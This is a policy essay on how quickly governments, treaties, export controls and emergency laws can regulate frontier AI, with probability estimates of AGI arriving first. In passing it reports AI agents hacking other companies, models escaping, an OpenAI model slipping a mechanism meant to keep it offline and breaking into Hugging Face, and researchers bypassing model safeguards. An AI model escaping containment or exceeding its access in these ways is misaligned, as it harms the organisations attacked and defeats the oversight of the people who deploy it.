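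The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied.

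The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, so they don't clearly cover an accident with an unreleased model during a company's own testing. This gap matters for AGI because a developer will probably have it internally before selling it. Developers also get extra time, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Postponing the high-risk duties

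The duties for high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing both. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12 months.

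The EU took 250 days to pass the Omnibus, which postponed duties under the AI Act, compared with 39 months to bring the original Act into force. The Omnibus was a much smaller job, but it also had a deadline, because companies would have faced the old duties in August if the talks had failed. Parliament and the Council faced no comparable consequence if they took another six months over the original Act.

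The official reason for the delay was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards, which companies can use to show that they comply. *Governing rapid technological change* places the Omnibus among deregulatory measures that respond to geopolitical competition. Both explanations are plausible, since governments under pressure to deregulate will readily accept missing standards as a reason to wait. Either way, a law's start date is best treated as the earliest possible one when the law depends on unfinished technical work.

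High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But developers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, more than nine years after the Commission's proposal. Under the middle weights, AGI has about a 48% chance of arriving before then.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so it weakened frontier safety less than the headlines about it might suggest. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. That ban applied from December 2, 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The EU can act quickly when governments agree on a narrow prohibition and can attach it to a law that is about to pass.

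### The parts of the Act built for change

Parliament and the Council let the Commission change some details through delegated acts, without a full new law. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the change, then Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. A simple change could therefore take effect within six to nine months. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

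The Commission can change the compute threshold this way. According to *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so falls under the stricter duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. When negotiators chose the figure in 2023, very few models exceeded it, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, which would help with models that improve by computing for longer while they answer, and can designate a model that falls below the threshold if its abilities are equivalent.

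Delegated acts can't change the essential elements of a law. The Commission could use one to bring more models under the Act, but not to require developers to get approval before release. That requirement would take a new law, which would have to go through all the same stages as the Act did.

The code of practice is more flexible. Independent experts drafted it from autumn 2024 with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. It explains in detail how developers can meet the Act's broad duties, for example by setting risk levels in advance and planning what to do if a model reaches them. The experts finished in July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed it.

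Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show some other way that it complies with the Act. The original Act let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The Omnibus removed that option, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need it. The code took about ten months to write, far less than the high-risk standards, and its drafters can revise it without asking Parliament, but it gives courts less to enforce.

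### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* asked specialists whether European rules could keep up. Its researchers, from the University of Turku and the think tank Demos Helsinki, ran a Delphi survey, which questions experts over several rounds and usually lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's. They used a version called a Policy Delphi, which maps disagreement instead of seeking consensus.

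In April 2024, researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions to take part in a survey. The first questionnaire was completed by 22 people and the second by 19. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part. The first questionnaire included the statement that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. About 81% of respondents thought this likely or very likely, and nobody thought it unlikely.

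The 81% represents 18 of 22 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. It wasn't random, as only 14% of those invited took part, and people who worry about regulatory gaps may have been more likely to answer. Just two respondents in the first round came from industry. The researchers did not ask people to revise their first-round answers, a step that gives a Delphi survey much of its value. The statement was also easy to agree with, because a single gap in ten years would make it true.

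In the second round, 84% of respondents said that enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities were important for keeping the rules up to date, and 67% called them very important. Updating the law through delegated and implementing acts came next, at 78%. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, scored lowest of the six proposed remedies. One respondent liked the Act's tools for change but noted that EU updates "have been slow" in the past.

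The panel was gloomier about other governments' help. Some 86% wanted strong global institutions for AI by 2030, but only 28% thought them likely.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the official briefing did not explain what the bill would cover, though observers widely expected it to focus on frontier safety.

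In 2025 the British government delayed its AI bill by at least a year so that it could write a broader one covering both safety and copyright, Tech Monitor reported. The next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, contained no AI bill. Copyright is one of the most bitterly disputed issues in AI policy, and including it created many new opponents for a plan aimed at a few companies. In America, by contrast, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act separated the frontier rules from a wider draft.

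In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. The government responded in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before a British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and that the government has no timetable for its own bill.

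Britain's last big technology law, the Online Safety Act, suggests how long an AI law might take. The government published its plans in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022. It became law in October 2023, and the regulator could enforce its first main duties in March 2025, three years after the bill was introduced. If ministers wait for the summit, introduce an AI bill in January 2028 and keep to that pace, the duties will bind companies from January 2031. Under the middle weights, AGI has a 53% chance of arriving by then.

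Britain could act much faster. A government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of the House's timetable, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. Another bill from the 2024 King's Speech, on cybersecurity, is still before Parliament. Burnham says the bill provides ways to add requirements but does not fully deal with AI.

Britain could draft its bill while it negotiates international principles, then adjust the details after the summit. There is a reasonable case for settling the principles first, since most frontier developers are American and could delay products in Britain if its rules were unusually strict. But the principles won't bind any company until governments write them into their own laws. Waiting for them would add at least a year to Britain's lead time just to avoid a few revisions.

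### China's quick rules and slow law

China has binding rules on particular uses of AI instead of a general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes most of these rules with other ministries, and the national legislature doesn't have to vote on them.

| Rule on | Draft published | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
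| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |

China's rules on generative AI took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, about two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public services that could influence opinion. In practice, this lets the government keep a chatbot off the market, which American regulators still cannot do.

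In exchange for this speed, China accepted narrow rules and little public debate. The assessments have mostly concerned political content, so a model that is very good at finding security holes could still pass. Officials also softened the generative AI rules between the draft and the final text, exempting research and development that isn't offered to the public in mainland China. This leaves a gap, similar to one in the EU's law, that would let a laboratory build AGI for its own use without triggering the rules.

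A general AI law has moved much more slowly in China. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in June 2023 and again in 2024, then left it off in 2025. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could apply to models before release, which would help to close that gap.

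China's past pace is a poor guide to how long the law will take, because the leadership can move very quickly once it wants something. The delay since 2023 probably reflects disagreement about how much to restrain an industry in which China is trying to catch up with the United States. If China's leaders come to see advanced AI as a threat to their own control, they could impose binding rules on Chinese developers within months, through a ministry if necessary.

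### Treaties

No single country can bind every frontier developer. Treaties could, but past treaties have taken a long time. The table starts each count at the first prominent public alarm, and identifying that alarm is a matter of judgement.

| Treaty | First alarm | Text opened for signature | In force | Years from alarm to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.6 |
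| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1945 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 24.6 |

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in a paper that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments spent the next decade arguing about whether the theory was right. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the treaty took effect 44 months later.

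A treaty that comes after a technology can still limit who else gets it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, diplomats failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. Ireland began campaigning for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and it took about another 11 years to enter into force. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs, and France and China didn't join until 1992. Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s.

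The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is the most encouraging example. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. Talks went on for years. Then, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the text in under two weeks, partly by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify.

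For AI, a reasonable starting point is May 2023, when Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A treaty would then enter into force around January 2033 at the pace of the test ban, or in late 2037 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol. Under the middle weights, AGI has about a 62% chance of arriving before January 2033.

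A more optimistic estimate counts from when the danger becomes obvious. If governments responded to the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 as quickly as they responded to the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, a treaty could be in force by about March 2030. There would still be a 44% chance of AGI arriving first. The comparison also understates the difficulty of an AI treaty. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, but nobody has a substitute for the most capable models that would satisfy a government worried about falling behind.

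### The US–China talks

Any treaty would need the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

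Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had publicly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to all military decisions made with AI. That would be a large step if both governments mean it, but neither can verify that the other is complying.

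The incident channel may matter sooner. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline with only a short memorandum and some teleprinters in August 1963, ten months after the missile crisis had shown how slowly messages passed between them. At the same speed, a US–China channel would work by July 2027, when AGI is still unlikely on the middle weights. The channel wouldn't limit what anyone builds, but it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, a danger that already exists.

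### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement on AI. In September 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham was offering Britain as an "honest broker". On November 30, he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

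*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

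Incident reporting and outside checks are the easiest to agree on, because EU law already provides for both and California law provides for incident reporting. The first guardrail is much harder. Nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a very capable model will do what people want, so a government could sign up to it without knowing whether any company complies.

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead this effort but needs the US and China to join. Britain has secured both countries' agreement before. It announced an AI safety summit in June 2023, and by that November both had signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration took only five months because it committed nobody to anything specific. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the US and Britain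 refused to sign the final statement.

The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. A compact agreed in November 2027 would therefore be closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the Montreal Protocol. Under the middle weights, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 15%, so the summit will probably happen before AGI, but many of the laws that depend on it may not. Burnham seems to see the problem, since he acknowledged that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit.

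## What governments can do within weeks or months

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. Governments have several tools that work this quickly, but most compel very little, and officials can drop them just as quickly, which is a problem if AGI is still a few years off. On the middle set of weights, there is about a two-thirds chance that AGI arrives after the next US president takes office in January 2029, so an order signed today would probably have to survive a change of president to still be in force when AGI arrives.

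| Tool | Who can use it | Time to take effect | What it can compel | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The US president | Days to sign, weeks to a year to carry out | Action by agencies, and by companies where a statute already allows it | Any president can revoke it in a day |
| Voluntary accord | A government and willing companies | Weeks | Nothing | A company stops complying |
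| Testing institute | Any government with money and staff | Three months to a year | Nothing, without a law behind it | Companies withhold their models |
| Export-control letter | The US Commerce Department | At once | A licence before foreigners get access | A second letter, or a court ruling |
| Consumer and privacy law | Regulators | Days to years | Changes to a product, or its withdrawal | A settlement or an appeal |
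| Emergency statute | A legislature | A week to a year | Almost anything constitutional | Another statute |

### Executive orders

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) got its binding power mainly from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Within 90 days, faster than Congress has ever moved on AI, companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to start telling the government about the training and sharing their safety test results.

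In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when the order ended after 448 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

Trump's own order on frontier models came 16 months later. He had planned to sign a version on May 21, 2026, but pulled it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that he approved a revised version on the night of June 1. Aides wrote the final wording the next morning, and he signed it that day.

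The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Several news reports described the period as 30 days before public release, but it comes before the release to partners, which may be earlier. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could meet its terms by offering a single day of access.

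Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Congress could still require licences, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get one under a different law.

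The agencies had until Saturday, August 1 to finish the review framework, and the White House announced the following Monday that it was final. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had released no document, testing metrics or start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the same on September 10. The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit, Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they had reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Meeting a deadline is easier when nobody outside can inspect the work, and agencies had been late with more visible tasks under Trump's earlier AI orders, such as publishing a list of "onerous" state laws (Axios'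 *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026)).

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the White House review would leave out cheaper models that anyone can download. These models are usually less capable, but nobody can recall them after release.

Amodei wanted the executive order to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). Trump could probably have revived Biden's reporting requirement without Congress, but a general power to block models that failed their tests would almost certainly require a new law.

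### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they stay within bounds, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

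The accord has no legal force, though it mentions that laws might one day codify its measures. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. They had not always worked. The OpenAI model that broke into the software company Hugging Face first got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The outside auditor is the most valuable addition because it may find such weaknesses before a model does.

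Nobody can yet say whether the companies are complying. The accord set no deadlines, and the companies agreed on the first ones with the administration's AI task force on December 3, 65 days after the signing. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31. The promise about boards is weaker, since companies "will aim to have" a committee meet by the same day, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

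If all six companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors two and a half years before the FRONTIER Act would require them in the typical case. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing and no duty to publish anything, and each will start by checking a company against standards the company wrote for itself.

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House two years before. Going by public evidence, the companies had kept a little over half of them on average, and OpenAI did best at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, which, like internal controls, is expensive and hard for outsiders to see.

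### Government testing institutes

Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November (since renamed the AI Security Institute), and by February 2024, ten months after the announcement, it was testing models before their release. The United States announced its own institute on November 1, 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models in August 2024, and it published its first pre-release test, done jointly with the British institute, that November. The difference is partly due to money, because Congress gave the American institute at most $10 million in its first year.

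Ten to 12 months is fast for a new public body, and both were quick partly because they needed no law. But without a law behind them, neither can require companies to hand over models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Britain probably had the best government testers in the world, yet another government's request lost it early access to the models that most needed testing. The EU's AI Office has less testing experience but can demand access to models.

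The June order gave the American institute no named role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson wouldn't explain why (Axios' *AI+ Government*). The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. This could get test results to decision-makers sooner, but it could also make testers reluctant to fail a model that the president wants released.

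### Export controls

The letter to Anthropic is the strongest and fastest action any Western government has taken against a frontier model. On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use them. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stopped the models from finding and exploiting unknown security holes. Anthropic couldn't quickly identify foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

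Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted users of Mythos. On June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), he wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 18 days. In that time the government got a safety improvement that no AI statute could have required.

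The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered all foreigners, wherever they were. It also treated prompting a model and getting an answer as an export. His department had said in three opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export, and a bill to change this is still before Congress.

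Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. According to the essay, this argument probably wouldn't succeed in court, because the rules don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, and the department dropped the requirement a week later.

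Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that such letters don't need the usual review by other departments (S&P Global (2026)). That makes them fast, but it also lets one department shut down a product in private, without publishing its evidence. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, similarly criticized replacing general rules with private letters.

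Kessler also said that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary review, so the review may be less voluntary than the order makes it sound. On June 26, another developer first released its new models to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

An export letter wouldn't necessarily stop a company from building AGI. It restricts who may use a model, so a developer with good identity checks could keep serving Americans. It would affect work inside a laboratory mainly by restricting foreign employees, whom the June letter covered until Lutnick exempted them. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a letter without that exemption would badly slow most of these companies.

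Governments can also withdraw broader export rules within months. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

### Consumer, privacy and product law

Other regulators can act without a new statute. On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then brought it back on April 28 with clearer privacy notices and a check on users' ages, as the authority had asked. The authority had power only over privacy, though, so it could not have objected to a model's hacking ability.

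The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, though it usually does so after the harm has occurred. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, over a system the chain had stopped using in 2020. The commission's power over deception could still give the White House Accord a little legal weight, because a company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit would be breaking the law.

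The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software. People harmed by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. The first judgments are probably years away, though developers' lawyers and insurers will react sooner. The rules won't help much with a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

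### Emergency statutes

Legislatures can do what none of these tools can, and they have sometimes done it quickly.

| Law | Shock | Bill or formal request | Signed | Days from shock | Days from bill or request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, September 15, 2008 | September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 | 13 |
| CARES Act | World Health Organization declares a pandemic, March 11, 2020 | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 16 | 8 |
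| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima, August 6, 1945 | December 20, 1945 | August 1, 1946 | 360 | 224 |

The official record shows the CARES Act taking 428 days, much longer than it really did, because congressional leaders put its text into an unrelated tax bill from January 2019.

All three followed an obvious shock, and each time officials had done some of the work beforehand. Treasury staff had outlined a plan to rescue banks in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed. The CARES Act paid people through the tax agency and lent to small firms through an existing loan programme. War Department lawyers were drafting an atomic energy bill before Hiroshima.

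Congress seems to have acted faster when its members agreed on what a law was for. In March 2020 nearly all of them wanted to replace lost income, and the Senate passed the relief bill 96–0. In 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue, then passed it four days later, after share prices had plunged. The atomic bomb was a bigger shock than either crisis, but politicians and scientists spent months fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control the technology. The War Department's bill, introduced in October 1945, failed because of this dispute, and a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became law. Three cases can't prove a pattern, but the slowest, which created a regulator for a dangerous new technology, is the most similar to regulating AI.

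Drafts of AI legislation already exist. Congress could start from the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the text that Anthropic published, and California officials have been administering a simpler law for nearly a year. AI has caused only a partial shock so far. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own, but few voters have been harmed by any of them.

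The United States has the least agreement on aims. The Senate talks stalled in September, and the administration doesn't accept that new rules are needed. When Axios asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about executives who call for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). A disaster would probably change some minds about whether to act, but it wouldn't settle who should run the tests or whether states should keep their own laws.

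Suppose a serious AI disaster happened on March 1, 2027. At the pace of 2008 or 2020, a law would follow within three weeks. At the pace of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it would follow in late February 2028. The commission created by that act took over on January 1, 1947, 513 days after Hiroshima. An AI regulator set up equally quickly would open in late July 2028. The chance of AGI arriving before then is about 24% on the middle weights, and probably higher if AI had just caused a disaster.

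### Whether crisis laws are bad laws

All three laws had serious flaws. Congress passed the bank rescue mainly so that the Treasury could buy bad mortgage assets, but 11 days after the signing the Treasury announced it would buy shares in banks instead. The inspector general for the small-business loans later estimated that $64 billion of them, about 8% of the total, were potentially fraudulent. The Atomic Energy Act cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the bomb under a wartime agreement that most of Congress didn't know about. It also barred companies from owning reactors, and Congress had to rewrite it in 1954.

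Haste is only one cause of badly designed laws. Of the three, the Atomic Energy Act took the longest and had the worst design flaws, and secrecy caused at least one of them. In 2008, Congress greatly improved the bank rescue in 13 days. The Treasury's three-page first draft would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions, but the final law allowed some review and added a special inspector general. Laws written slowly can also have large gaps, as the draft AI Act did when ChatGPT came out.

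The most likely mistake in an emergency AI law would be to cover only the kind of accident that prompted it. Trump's June order, which followed alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, already has this fault because it provides for testing models only for hacking. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded within days that broader AI safety was not the order's focus. After a major cyberattack, Congress could easily pass a strict law on cyberattacks that left out biological weapons and a developer's own use of its models. Legislators would be less likely to do so if they had a broader bill ready, with its scope already agreed.

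## What follows if the predictions are discounted

Drafting a bill before anyone needs it takes staff, committee time and political favours, and a government that doubts the lab leaders may think these are wasted. Whether they are wasted depends on the chance that AGI arrives before the rules are in place. Even if the government discounts the predictions fairly heavily, that chance is about 20–30% for a rule that takes four years. This is enough to justify preparations that take few resources, unless they would probably backfire. Drastic measures need stronger evidence or much larger benefits.

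### Stretching a date and mixing forecasts

One way to discount a leader's date is to stretch it. If the leader predicts AGI in two years and similar promises have taken twice as long as planned, the listener plans for four. This works for someone whose predictions tend to be too early by a similar amount each time, as Musk's have been. Stretching the date assumes that the leader is right about how AGI will come about and wrong only about the speed.

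A listener can instead mix the leader's forecast with a sceptic's, giving the leader's a weight of *w* and the sceptic's 1 − *w*, where *w* is the listener's probability that the leader's forecast is the right one to use. Mixing makes sense when the listener doubts the leader's motives, or doubts that today's methods can produce AGI at all, because the leader is then either roughly right or badly wrong.

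To put numbers on this, assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it hasn't arrived yet. The median *m* then determines the whole forecast, and the chance that AGI arrives within a lead time of *L* years is

$$P(L) = 1 - 2^{-L/m}$$

Suppose the leaders' median is two years and the sceptic's is 15. For a rule that takes four years, the leaders' forecast gives a 75% chance of being late and the sceptic's gives 17%. A listener who puts a quarter of the weight on the leaders gets

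$$0.25 \times 75\% + 0.75 \times 17\% \approx 31\%$$

If the leaders' predictions get only a tenth of the weight, the chance is about 23%. If the weight stays at a quarter and the lead time falls to one year, the chance is about 11%.

The mixed forecast with *w* at a quarter has a median of just over nine years and gives a 31% chance that AGI arrives before a rule that takes four years to make. Stretching the leaders' two-year forecast to the same median would give 26%. The mixture has a higher near-term risk because a quarter of its weight is on the forecast that AGI is very close. An official who reports only the median, "about nine years", leaves out the almost one in three chance that the rule will be late.

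Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, object to middle positions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that combining their view with the *AI 2027* scenario risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This is a good argument against a compromise in which AI partly transforms the world by some date in between. But someone who doesn't know which account is true can still assign a probability to each, because this doesn't require combining them.

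### How much the inputs matter

The table keeps the medians at two and 15 years and varies the other two inputs.

| Weight on the leaders' forecast | 1-year lead time | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| 10% | 7% | 13% | 23% | 31% |
| 25% | 11% | 19% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 17% | 29% | 46% | 56% |

The chance of being late starts at 31%. Cutting the weight given to the leaders' predictions from 25% to 10% lowers it by eight percentage points, while cutting the lead time from four years to one lowers it by 20. A government that doubts the predictions therefore gains more from shortening its lead time than from deciding whether to believe Altman.

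Changing the medians affects the result less than one might expect. With a four-year lead time and a quarter of the weight on the leaders, a sceptic's median of ten years gives a 37% chance that AGI arrives within the lead time, and a median of 30 years gives 25%. If the sceptic's median stays at 15 years and the leaders' median is one, three or five years, the chance is 36%, 28% or 23%. Combining the longest medians, five years for the leaders and 30 for the sceptic, still gives 17%. With no weight on the leaders, the sceptic's median would have to be 54 years to bring the chance down to 5%.

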